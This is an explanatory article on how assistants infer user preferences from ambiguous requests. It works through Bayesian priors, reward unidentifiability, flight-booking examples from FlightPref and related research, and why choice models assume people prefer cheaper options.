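# Using Assumptions About What People Usually Want to Interpret Ambiguous Requests

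## Why must an assistant assume anything about what people want?

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Booking sites, recommendation systems and AI assistants all have to do this, but one request or purchase shows only a small part of what someone cares about. These systems have to fill in the rest with assumptions about what people usually want. A common assumption is that people prefer the cheaper option when all else is equal.

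*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight," when that flight is also an expensive one. Suppose the screen shows JetBlue at $300, leaving at 10 a.m., Delta at $260, leaving at 6 a.m., and American at $280, also leaving at 6 a.m. The request makes clear which flight to book, but not why the user wants it. The user may like JetBlue. They may hate getting up early, and have named the airline because that was the quickest way to identify the 10 a.m. flight. Or an employer might be paying, so the user didn't consider the price.

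The reason starts to matter the next day, when the same user writes "book me something for Thursday". Thursday's flights are JetBlue at 6 a.m. for $300, Delta at 6 a.m. for $200, and American at 10 a.m. for $320.

| What the user wants | Today's choice | Thursday's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low fares, but JetBlue is worth $50 extra | JetBlue | Delta |
| Low fares, but leaving after 8 a.m. is worth $150 extra | JetBlue | American |
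| JetBlue at any price | JetBlue | JetBlue |
| The dearest flight | JetBlue | American |
| Nothing in particular | Any of the three | Any of the three |

Every row fits today's request, and the first three rows lead to three different bookings on Thursday.

### From one choice to a probability for each preference

Each row of the table puts a reward function into words. A reward function describes numerically what a person wants, and for flights it is usually a set of weights on features such as price, duration and airline. Lin and colleagues write it as r(x) = θ · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of flight x and θ lists the weights. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The user in the first row has a weight of −1 on each dollar of the fare and +50 on JetBlue, so today's flights score −250, −260 and −280, with JetBlue narrowly ahead.

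The assistant cannot observe θ, so it has to work with probabilities. The prior, P(θ), is the probability of each possible set of weights before any evidence from this user. The likelihood, P(c | θ), is how probable the observed choice or utterance c would be if the user had those weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, which is the probability of each set of weights after the evidence:

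P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all candidate weights makes the probabilities add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for this treatment because a typical problem of this kind contains too little information to determine a single answer. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, framed the same problem in terms of statistical decision theory, also starting with a prior over reward functions and ending with a posterior.

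A likelihood requires some account of how wants turn into choices. The simplest account is that people always pick the option that is best for them. It is also brittle, since a single careless click would then rule out the user's true preferences for good. Most researchers instead assume noisily rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

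P(x | θ, C) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)), summing over every option y in the set C

The number β sets how reliably a person picks the best option. At zero they pick at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking it. With a β of 0.1 per dollar, the user in the first row chooses JetBlue about 71% of the time and Delta about 26%. With a β of 0.01, the probabilities for the three flights are 38%, 34% and 28%, so the user shows only a slight preference.

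*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula from a fairly weak assumption: a person's choices fall, on average, a fixed distance short of the best one and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. In their models, people always take the best option and look erratic only because the observer cannot see everything that bears on the decision. On that reading, a user who takes the 6 a.m. Delta flight has a good reason to, perhaps a friend on board. The formula covers random slips and hidden reasons, but not systematic errors, which are a harder problem.

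It also depends on the set C, the options that the person passed over. Jeon and colleagues warn that it is risky to assume this set when nobody observed it. If a user searched for JetBlue and never saw the cheaper Delta fare, an assistant that assumes they turned it down will conclude that they care less about money than they do.

### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the field its first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

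One member of that set is the function that is zero everywhere. Any behaviour is optimal for somebody who wants nothing in particular, so no number of experiments can exclude this explanation, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The same wants can also be expressed in different units, just as a price can be given in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes describe the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard both of these problems as superficial. The serious problem is that two reward functions can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead to different behaviour in some other situation.

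Assuming that choice is noisily rational helps a little. Under that model, a user with no preferences picks each of three flights a third of the time, so ten JetBlue bookings in a row would have a probability of about one in 59,000, which is strong evidence against the zero function. But doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the model can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists this ambiguity among the reasons that rewards are not generally unique.

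More data often resolves this ambiguity, but more data of the same kind may not. Suppose a user flies the same route every week, and the JetBlue flight is always the only one that leaves after 8 a.m. The bookings then depend only on the sum of the weights the user places on JetBlue and on late departures. A $150 preference for JetBlue, a $150 preference for late departures and an even mixture of the two all predict the same bookings, so even a thousand bookings could not distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions induce exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

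When decisions come in a sequence, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose each situation a person can be in has an arbitrary bonus, and the reward for every action is changed by adding the discounted bonus they can expect in the next situation and subtracting the bonus of the present one. These changes cancel over a whole course of action, so the same behaviour remains optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem, which holds however rich the data. Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. That function fits the person's recorded choices perfectly but doesn't explain them. It may also fail as soon as conditions change, because rewards altered in this way depend on the old odds of moving from one situation to another. If an airline's passengers start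 to miss more connections, two reward functions that used to rank the same trip best can rank different trips best.

Observing a person in varied environments does help. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the person's reward function, although behavior can't fix the function's units or rule out that the person is indifferent to every outcome. An experimenter may have that control, but a booking assistant is limited to the flights airlines happen to sell, and it has to act on the first request, long before it has seen the person choose in many different situations.

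### A uniform prior is also an assumption

When behaviour fits several reward functions, a uniform prior, which treats every set of preferences under consideration as equally likely, is a substantive assumption about people, even though it may seem neutral. If the weight on price runs from −1, a strong wish to pay less, to +1, a strong wish to pay more, a uniform prior treats a wish for more expensive flights as exactly as common as a wish for cheaper ones. Hardly anyone would believe this about travellers if they had to state it explicitly.

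Lin and colleagues used a uniform prior, which was correct for their study because they gave volunteers randomly drawn preferences to act out. For people's real preferences, they suggest modelling a natural prior instead, for example that people tend to prefer cheaper flights.

A uniform distribution over what people want depends on the units used to measure it. Suppose a traveller's willingness to pay, the most money they would give up for an improvement, is between $10 and $100 for an hour less travel. If the probability is spread evenly over that range, the chance that the figure is below $20 is about 11%. The same trade can be described as the number of extra hours the traveller would accept to save $100, which is between 1 and 10. A figure below $20 then corresponds to more than 5 hours, and an even spread over the hours gives that a chance of about 56%. The probability changes with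 the units, even though the designer has learned nothing new about the traveller.

A designer who leaves out the prior still makes an assumption about what people want. Ng and Russell did not use a prior. Many reward functions fitted the behaviour they observed, so they preferred those that separated it most from the alternatives. This selection rule also contained an assumption about rewards. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, when the observed behaviour is optimal and completely known, the original algorithm gives the same answer as taking the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which expects most rewards to be close to zero.

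If a prior is explicit, people can at least debate it and improve it. Ramachandran and Amir tested one in simulated adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Their prior assumed that similar situations tend to have related rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. This prior recovered the true rewards better than uniform or Gaussian priors did. But the experimenters knew how such games work, so the result shows how much a well-matched prior can help without guaranteeing that a designer will guess correctly about people.

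The list of features is a further assumption. If it contains only price, duration and airline, a wish to avoid a particular airport has, in effect, a prior probability of zero. Missing factors still affect the data, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cautions that a learned reward can absorb constraints and beliefs that the model omits. The traveller whose employer pays would then appear to prefer expensive flights.

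### Which flight, and why that flight

If the screen had shown two JetBlue flights, the request would have been ambiguous in a different way. "The JetBlue flight" could have meant the morning one or the evening one, and the assistant would have had to work out which. Booking the right flight would have resolved that ambiguity. Research on how listeners interpret language in context has mostly studied this kind of ambiguity, about what a speaker is referring to.

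Booking the flight doesn't resolve the ambiguity about why the user wants it, and this is the ambiguity that affects later decisions. It is easily confused with ambiguity about which flight the user wants, because the same words can identify a flight and give a reason for choosing it. When a user says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", Lin and colleagues ask whether the user likes JetBlue in general or is just using the name as a convenient label for a flight that is attractive on other grounds. The airline's name may be the best evidence about the user's next trip if it is a reason, but it is no evidence if it is only a label.

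An assistant doesn't always need to know the reasons behind a user's choice. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity does no harm when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the application at hand. If Thursday's JetBlue flight had been the cheapest of the three and the only one to leave after 8 a.m., the assistant could have booked it without knowing which of the first three rows of the table described its user. With the flights actually on offer, those rows lead to different bookings, and the evidence so far, one sentence about one flight, isn't enough to tell which row is right. At the cold start, when a system has seen no choices from a new user, the assistant lacks even that evidence. "Book me something for Thursday" may be the first thing the user ever types, and if the assistant books a flight without asking, it is relying on the prior alone.

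## How does a prior settle an ambiguous request?

When one choice fits several explanations, the prior determines how much weight the assistant gives each one. An example with only six possible users can be worked through in full. A user chooses a $400 JetBlue flight over an otherwise identical $250 Delta flight. The next week, the assistant has to decide which of two JetBlue flights to book, and they differ only in price.

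The user's reward function has two parts. The first is a weight on whichever flight is dearer: −1 if the user prefers cheaper flights, 0 if price makes no difference, and +1 if the user prefers dearer ones. The second is a bonus for JetBlue, which is 2 if the user likes the airline and 0 otherwise. Each bonus has a probability of one half, whatever the user thinks about price. The Delta flight is the cheaper one and gets no bonus, so it always scores 0, and the JetBlue flight scores s, the sum of the two parts. If choice is noisily rational, with β set to 1, the user picks JetBlue with probability

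exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A user who prefers cheaper flights and likes JetBlue gives the JetBlue flight a score of −1 + 2 = 1, and so picks it with probability 0.73. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other five users. The last column is the average of the two before it, because both bonuses are equally likely.

| Weight on the dearer flight | Picks JetBlue, if they like it | Picks JetBlue, if they don't care | Average |
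|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (prefers cheaper) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0 (price makes no difference) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +1 (prefers dearer) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

These averages are the likelihoods. To get the posterior, the assistant multiplies each one by the prior probability of its price weight, then divides by the sum of these products. A uniform prior gives each price weight a probability of one third. A prior learned from other travellers might give 0.80 to preferring cheaper flights, 0.15 to indifference and 0.05 to preferring more expensive ones.

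| Weight on the dearer flight | Uniform prior × likelihood | Posterior | Learned prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 × 0.50 = 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.400 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.333 × 0.69 = 0.230 | 0.34 | 0.15 × 0.69 = 0.104 | 0.19 |
| +1 | 0.333 × 0.84 = 0.281 | 0.41 | 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.677 | 1 | 0.546 | 1 |

Both of next week's flights are with JetBlue, so the bonus cancels out and only the expected weight on the more expensive flight matters. Under the uniform prior, that weight is 0.414 − 0.246, or about +0.17, so the assistant books the more expensive flight. It spends extra money on an otherwise identical flight because the user once bought an expensive ticket. Under the learned prior, the weight is 0.077 − 0.733, or about −0.66, so the assistant books the cheaper flight.

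The learned prior doesn't have to be very accurate to prevent this. The user's choice is 0.84 / 0.50 = 1.68 times as probable if they prefer more expensive flights than if they prefer cheaper ones, so the assistant will book the cheaper flight whenever its prior favours a preference for cheaper flights by more than 1.68 to 1. A prior of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 would be enough. Raising β, so that the user chooses more reliably, never pushes the ratio above 2, because a user who prefers cheaper flights would still pick JetBlue half the time. However, enough choices of the same kind would overturn even the stronger prior.

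The two priors sometimes lead to the same booking. If the original pair of flights came up again, the JetBlue flight would have an expected score of about 1.43 under the uniform prior and 0.75 under the learned one, and the assistant would book it either way.

### The prior on price also changes what the assistant believes about JetBlue

Before the user chose, the probability that they like JetBlue was 0.50. Afterwards it is 0.63 under the uniform prior and 0.70 under the learned one, even though the two priors treat the airline identically. The first figure comes from averaging the column for users who like JetBlue, which gives 0.855, then halving it because only half of users like the airline, and dividing by the total of 0.677. For the second, the same column weighted by the learned prior is

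0.80 × 0.731 + 0.15 × 0.881 + 0.05 × 0.953 = 0.765

and half of that, divided by 0.546, is 0.70.

The increase occurs because a preference for expensive flights and a preference for JetBlue could each explain the purchase. When the learned prior makes the first explanation improbable, the second becomes more likely, an effect statisticians call explaining away. If the assistant were certain that the user prefers cheaper flights, the probability that they like JetBlue would rise to 0.73. If it were certain that they prefer more expensive ones, the probability would be only 0.57, because such a user would probably have bought the $400 ticket from any airline.

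A mistake about a traveller's price preference can therefore cause a mistake about another preference. An assistant with the learned prior will infer that a traveller who likes expensive flights and has no interest in JetBlue likes the airline.

### Wording as evidence

A user who types a request chooses words as well as a flight. In the example, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would both get the same ticket, and Lin and colleagues treat the choice between such labels as evidence about what mattered to the user. Their model of the speaker mixes two reasons for saying something:

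P(u | θ, C) = α × P_action(u | θ, C) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the utterance, θ the user's weights and C the flights on offer. In the action part, the user picks a flight and then finds words that will get the listener to book it:

P_action(u | θ, C) = Σ P_refer(u | x, C) × P(x | θ, C), summing over every flight x in C

In the reward part, the user describes their tastes regardless of which flights are on the screen. The number α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, sets how much the user cares about getting today's flight versus telling the assistant what they like. At 1 they care only about the flight, and at 0 only about conveying their tastes.

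The listener inverts this model with Bayes' rule, asking which weights would have made the speaker likely to say what they said:

P(θ | u, C) ∝ P(u | θ, C) × P(θ)

After each request the posterior becomes the prior for the next one.

Some simple rules for speaking are enough to apply this to the JetBlue example. Suppose the user has four phrases to choose from, "the JetBlue flight", "the Delta flight", "the expensive flight" and "the cheap flight", and α is one half. When pointing to a flight, the user is equally likely to use its airline or its price. When describing their tastes, they mention each thing they want in proportion to its strength, or pick a phrase at random if they want nothing in particular. A user who likes JetBlue and prefers cheaper flights will then say "the JetBlue flight" with probability

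½ × (½ × 0.73) + ½ × ⅔ = 0.52

The same calculation for all six users gives the following posteriors. The click rows repeat the earlier results, where the assistant saw the choice and heard nothing.

| Evidence | Prior on price | Likes JetBlue | Prefers cheaper | Prefers dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click on the JetBlue flight | Uniform | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| "The JetBlue flight" | Uniform | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
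| "The expensive flight" | Uniform | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| A click on the JetBlue flight | Learned | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| "The JetBlue flight" | Learned | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| "The expensive flight" | Learned | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The user's wording strongly affects what the assistant believes about the airline. Under the uniform prior, "the expensive flight" lowers the probability that the user likes JetBlue below its starting point of 0.50, since a user who liked the airline would probably have named it. The wording has less effect on what the assistant believes about price. After "the JetBlue flight", an assistant with the uniform prior still leans slightly towards booking the more expensive of next week's flights. An assistant with the learned prior books the cheaper one after either phrase, because it infers that the user probably said "expensive" just to identify the flight.

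### What FlightPref measured

Lin and colleagues tested their model on FlightPref, a game in which pairs of online workers played a customer and an assistant. Flights had eight features: price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, arrival time before a meeting, and one feature for each of four airlines. The customer received a secret weight for each feature, drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and began by describing the best of three flights. In each of the next five rounds, three new flights appeared, and the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so customers had reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

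The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games and set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation. The model took the assistant's place in those games, and the researchers checked its estimate of the customer's weights on 1,000 new sets of three flights. Held-out accuracy is how often the estimated and true weights pick the same best flight, and guessing would score 33%.

| What the listener learns from | Held-out accuracy |
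|---|---|
| Only the flight the customer asked for | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

A listener that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%. Most of the gain over the action-only listener came from treating words as descriptions, and including the actions added another 1.3 percentage points. That advantage grew over the course of a game. Customers tended to repeat the features they felt most strongly about, while each new flight they asked for revealed something about the features they hadn't mentioned. Modeling how speakers choose their words also helped. Two versions that inferred weights directly from words scored 53.6% and 52.7%. All these figures come from the pairs who communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

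The results also come from people with invented preferences. Because the weights were random, about two fifths of customers were supposed to want higher fares, and one wrote that "paying more is important". An assistant that assumed customers wanted cheaper flights would have been wrong about price as often as it was right. FlightPref, with its uniform prior, therefore could not have shown any benefit from the natural prior that Lin and colleagues left to future work. The 59.1% measures how much a listener can learn when knowing common tastes doesn't help.

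The 2022 listener ran on small networks built around BERT, an early language model. Flight choice is still used for testing, most recently in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which puts language models in the assistant's role. Much of the later work on combining language with behaviour comes from robotics, where the ambiguity is the same but the features are things like distance from a laptop.

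### Is the user talking about today or in general?

Lin and colleagues fixed α at one half for every utterance, although some customers were clearly describing their tastes and others were only indicating which flight they wanted. Choosing the better of the action-only and description-only listeners in hindsight for each round would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. A real assistant can't choose in hindsight, so it has to infer from the words how far ahead the speaker is thinking.

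Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, built a listener that does this. They describe a speaker by a horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make on the strength of one utterance. The value of an utterance to such a speaker is

(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

When the horizon H is 1, meaning only the present choice matters, an instruction such as "take that one" works best. With a longer horizon, it is more useful to describe what is good and bad in general. The listener doesn't know H, so it infers the horizon and the weights together. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present choice, so the listener should generalise from it more cautiously than from a description.

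Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people who acted as guides for mushroom-picking tourists and produced 2,772 utterances. Nearly all the guides used both instructions and descriptions, and they shifted towards descriptions when a tourist had more patches to visit (a longer horizon). A listener that took the utterances literally would have earned an average reward of 0.79 on future patches. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, one given the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. People evidently didn't follow the theory exactly, and a listener with some uncertainty about the speaker did better as a result. But that listener had a uniform prior over the mushroom weights, as the FlightPref listener had over flights.

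### What to infer when the user doesn't mention price

Suppose the user in the JetBlue example explains the choice by saying "because it's JetBlue". The user hasn't mentioned price, and researchers have proposed two quite different ways to interpret that omission.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that a feature people don't mention is irrelevant. They ask people to choose between two options and say which features mattered, then create extra training comparisons by swapping the options' values for all the other features while keeping the same winner. If someone chooses JetBlue at $400 over Delta at $250 and says that only the airline mattered, the method would add a comparison in which JetBlue at $250 is chosen over Delta at $400. The price difference favours the winner in one comparison and the loser in the other, so the learned weight on price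 moves towards zero.

Peng and colleagues tried this on descriptions that FlightPref customers had written for 20 sets of weights, using GPT-4 to extract the relevant features. The method learned accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than a standard method that used only comparisons. A study in which 36 people judged mushrooms had the same result, and participants who added descriptions didn't find the task significantly harder. The benefit was greatest when only a few features mattered.

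Both experiments assigned preferences to people, which probably makes silence about a preference more informative than it would be in ordinary life. A FlightPref customer whose hidden preference is for low fares has no reason to think the assistant will guess it. A real traveller may leave out price because everybody knows that people like to save money. If an assistant takes that to mean the traveller doesn't care about price, it discards an assumption the traveller was relying on.

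*QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, uses a prior to keep the weights of unmentioned features close to their current values. The system learns from people who correct a robot or a simulated car by hand while saying what is wrong. A language model lists the features that the remark concerns, suggests a change to each weight, and assigns a confidence to each suggestion. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on the current estimate. It is wide for features that the remark concerns, which lets their weights change, and very narrow for the rest.

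In the flight example, suppose the assistant has a weight of −1 on higher price and 0 on JetBlue, and proposes the $250 Delta ticket. The user switches to the $400 JetBlue flight. A method that learns only from the correction multiplies the change in each feature by the prior variance of its weight, then adds the result to that weight. If both features change by 1 and both variances are 1, the weight on JetBlue rises to 1 and the weight on price rises to 0, so a single correction removes the assumption that the user prefers cheaper flights. If the user also says "I'd rather fly JetBlue" and the system narrows the variance on price to 0.01, the weight on price rises only to −0.99, while the weight on JetBlue can still change.

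The full update also includes the language model's suggestion. For each feature i it is

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + (σᵢ² × ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

where ΔΦᵢ is the change the person made by hand, μᵢ is the change the language model suggests, σᵢ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion and Λᵢ is one divided by the prior variance. When the language model is confident, σᵢ² is small and the words dominate. When it is unsure, the system relies more on what the person did.

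In simulations, a version that updated only from the words did about as well as the full system, because the simulated remarks corresponded neatly to the features. The match was less neat in a study with 15 non-expert drivers, who said things like "move to the right lane", which names none of the features. One driver told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The error in the learned behaviour was 0.46 with both language and steering corrections, 0.57 with language alone and 0.58 with steering corrections alone. Abi Nader and colleagues assume the language model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, and list proper calibration as an open problem.

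### When the words and the behaviour are both unclear

An instruction can be too vague to show which features it concerns. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) consider a person who guides a robot arm around a table and says only "Stay away", without specifying what to avoid. The path alone could reflect several wishes. The researchers give a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it what would explain the difference between the paths. If the arm made a detour around a laptop, the person probably meant to keep it away from the laptop.

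The language model recovered the intended instruction in 76.4% of cases in a test where only one feature mattered at a time. The system then penalises the learned reward function if its output changes with features that the clarified instruction makes irrelevant. With clear instructions, an earlier method that fed the words into the reward function needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

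The comparison with the shortest path relies on the assumption that people usually take the direct route unless something else matters more. In flight booking, an assistant could similarly assume that people usually want the cheapest ticket. It would then look for a reason whenever a user paid more than they had to, which is how the learned prior led it to JetBlue.

Combining a person's words and actions can improve what a system does even when it hardly improves the system's best guess. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) simulated 967 cooking sessions in which a robot helped somebody who had stated a loose preference, such as something sweet, and had started to cook. The robot had no list of possible recipes. Using both words and actions, and without asking any questions, its top guess was the right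 dish 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for a small language model given only the stated preferences and 49.8% for a system given only the actions. But the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 13.1 for the language model and 11.8 for the actions-only system. It scored each possible step against all the dishes that were still plausible, so it could often do something useful, such as fetching an ingredient they shared, before it had identified the right one.

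These systems draw on general knowledge about people, mostly through a language model, but they don't necessarily have a prior over how much people care about each thing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to decide from a person's corrections which features belong in the reward function, and uses demonstrations to determine their weights. If somebody says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to electronic devices in general, and remove the feature for a bowl that doesn't matter. In seven simulated navigation tests, it scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The researchers note that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

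The prior over the weights is still uniform. If a traveller told such a system to "watch the fare", it could add price to its list of features, but it would need to see the traveller choose some flights before it could infer that they wanted a low fare.

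## Why assume that people prefer cheaper options, and where does the assumption fail?

A system that has just added price to its list of features still has to decide whether to give it a positive or negative weight. The usual assumption is that most people take the cheaper of two otherwise identical options, so the weight is negative for most people. For example, the assumption predicts that a traveller choosing between a $200 seat and a $230 seat on the same plane, with the same baggage allowance and refund terms, will take the $200 seat.

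The assumption is that a higher price makes an option less attractive, but it doesn't specify by how much, so it doesn't imply that people want the cheapest option available. On the Thursday in the first example, the traveller who would pay $150 more to leave after 8 a.m. books American at $320 over Delta at $200, but would still be glad of a $20 discount on the American fare. Always booking the lowest fare requires the much stronger assumption that price outweighs everything else combined.

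"Alike in everything else" has to include everything the person cares about, even things the system doesn't record. A traveller who pays $30 extra for a refundable seat is paying for the option of a refund and may still prefer lower prices.

### What a saved dollar is worth

People prefer to pay less because money has other uses. The $30 saved on an airline seat could go towards dinner or rent, so even someone with no interest in bargains usually has a better use for it than paying a higher fare. Accordingly, Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, defines the price weight as minus the marginal utility of income, where marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person would get from one more dollar.

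An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who has a lot of money. One demand model, which *Fixed-Point Approaches to Computing Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Mixed Logit Demand* (2010) attributes to Petrin, captures this by making satisfaction depend on the logarithm of the income left after paying the price. Suppose a fare rises from $200 to $300. A person with $2,000 a month loses log(1,800/1,700), or about 0.057, in satisfaction. A person with $8,000 a month loses log(7,800/7,700), or about 0.013, so the loss is more than four times as large for the poorer traveller.

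Hess uses a different formula, in which the price weight of a person with average income is multiplied by

(income / average income)^λ

The number λ is estimated from data and is negative if richer people care less about price. With a λ of −0.5, a person with four times the average income has half the usual price weight. Willingness to pay for an improvement is its weight divided by the size of the price weight, so this person would pay twice as much for a later departure, even though they dislike early mornings no more than anyone else.

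### Ruling out a taste for higher prices

Price weights vary from person to person, so a choice model needs a distribution for them. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3% of people have a positive weight and would choose the more expensive of two identical flights. Many modellers exclude these people by writing the price weight as −exp(b) and giving b the normal distribution instead. Because exponentials are always positive, the weight is always negative, and its size follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values and many values close to zero.

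Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, a guide to software for estimating choice models, explains that modellers force the sign of price's weight because most people prefer price decreases to increases. Some software does this automatically. For example, a command described in *Using bayesmixedlogit and bayesmixedlogitwtp in Stata* (2023) always gives price a weight of −exp(b), which is negative for any value of b.

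Forcing the weight on price to be negative assumes that everyone, not just most people, prefers cheaper options. A preference for higher prices then has a prior probability of zero, and nothing the user chooses can raise it. The closest the model can get to a user who likes high prices is a weight just below zero, which makes the choice between two flights that differ only in price almost a coin toss. If the user picked the more expensive flight ten times in a row, the model could explain this only as chance, with a probability below one in a thousand. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a softer version, in which a language model supplies the centre of a normal prior. The centre is always negative for cost, but the prior still makes a taste for higher prices possible, though unlikely.

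The lognormal distribution also distorts estimates of willingness to pay, which are calculated by dividing a feature's weight by the price weight. When the price weight is close to zero, the estimate becomes huge. Suppose all travellers put the same weight on leaving after 8 a.m., and the median traveller would pay $50 for it. If b has a standard deviation of 1, the average willingness to pay is $82. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is $154, and about 6% of travellers would supposedly pay more than $500 to leave after 8 a.m.

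An assistant that used this average would pay up to $154 extra on behalf of a new user. If it kept the same prior but maximised the user's expected score, as in the earlier examples, it would pay no more than $16, because people in the lognormal's other tail have very large price weights and dominate that way of averaging.

Real data produce the same inflated averages. Hole and Kolstad (2010), in *Mixed logit estimation of willingness to pay distributions*, analysed the choices of 296 students in Tanzania who were about to qualify as clinical officers, health workers who often do the work of doctors. Each student made 16 choices between two hypothetical jobs, so wages replaced price and the forced sign was positive. When the model gave every student the same wage weight, it estimated that the average student would give up 237,000 shillings a month for a job with decent infrastructure. When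 the wage weights followed a lognormal distribution, that estimate rose to 466,000, although the starting salary was just above 200,000. The average for the chance of further education after two years of service was 849,000. The medians under the lognormal distribution were much lower, at 224,000 for infrastructure and 404,000 for education.

The lognormal model fitted the students' choices considerably better than the model with a single wage weight, which was a reason to keep it. When Hole and Kolstad then put the distribution directly on willingness to pay, the averages fell back to roughly those of the simpler model, and the best version fitted the choices almost as well as the best of the earlier models. Train and Weeks, in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space*, had also found that distributions placed on the weights fitted the data better but gave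 less reasonable figures for willingness to pay.

Helveston concludes from studies like these that modelling willingness to pay directly generally gives more reasonable results. Hess objects that the two approaches are ways of writing one model, and give different answers only when the modeller has assumed different things about people. The approaches are exactly equivalent if all the weights are lognormal and the model leaves their correlations free. The trouble often comes from assuming that the weights are independent. Assuming that the weight on price is independent of the weight on time implies that people who care more about price will pay less to save an hour. Assuming instead that it is independent of willingness to pay implies that those people also care more about time. Neither assumption is neutral, and Hess seems right that the results in both cases depend on what the modeller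 assumes about people.

The part of the distribution near zero matters most for expensive purchases. *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) notes that this tail determines which consumers remain relevant as prices rise. A modeller who chose the lognormal only to get the sign right has therefore also made a strong assumption about who buys the most expensive tickets.

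### When people choose the dearer option

People do sometimes pick the more expensive of two options that look the same. A shopper who knows little about wine may face two bottles with the same grape, region and year, priced at $8 and $15, and take the $15 bottle because it is probably better. Suppose the shopper loses w units of satisfaction for each dollar spent, values quality at q per unit, and expects quality to rise by k units with each extra dollar of price. The overall weight on price is then

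q × k − w

which is positive whenever q × k is larger than w. The shopper still dislikes paying. If a trusted friend said that the two bottles contained the same wine, k would drop to zero and the $8 bottle would win. An assistant that has read the reviews can be in the friend's position, so it shouldn't copy the shopper's habit of buying the dearer bottle. Hole and Kolstad warn of a similar confusion in their own data, where a strong wish for further education may partly be a wish for the higher salary that education brings in Tanzania.

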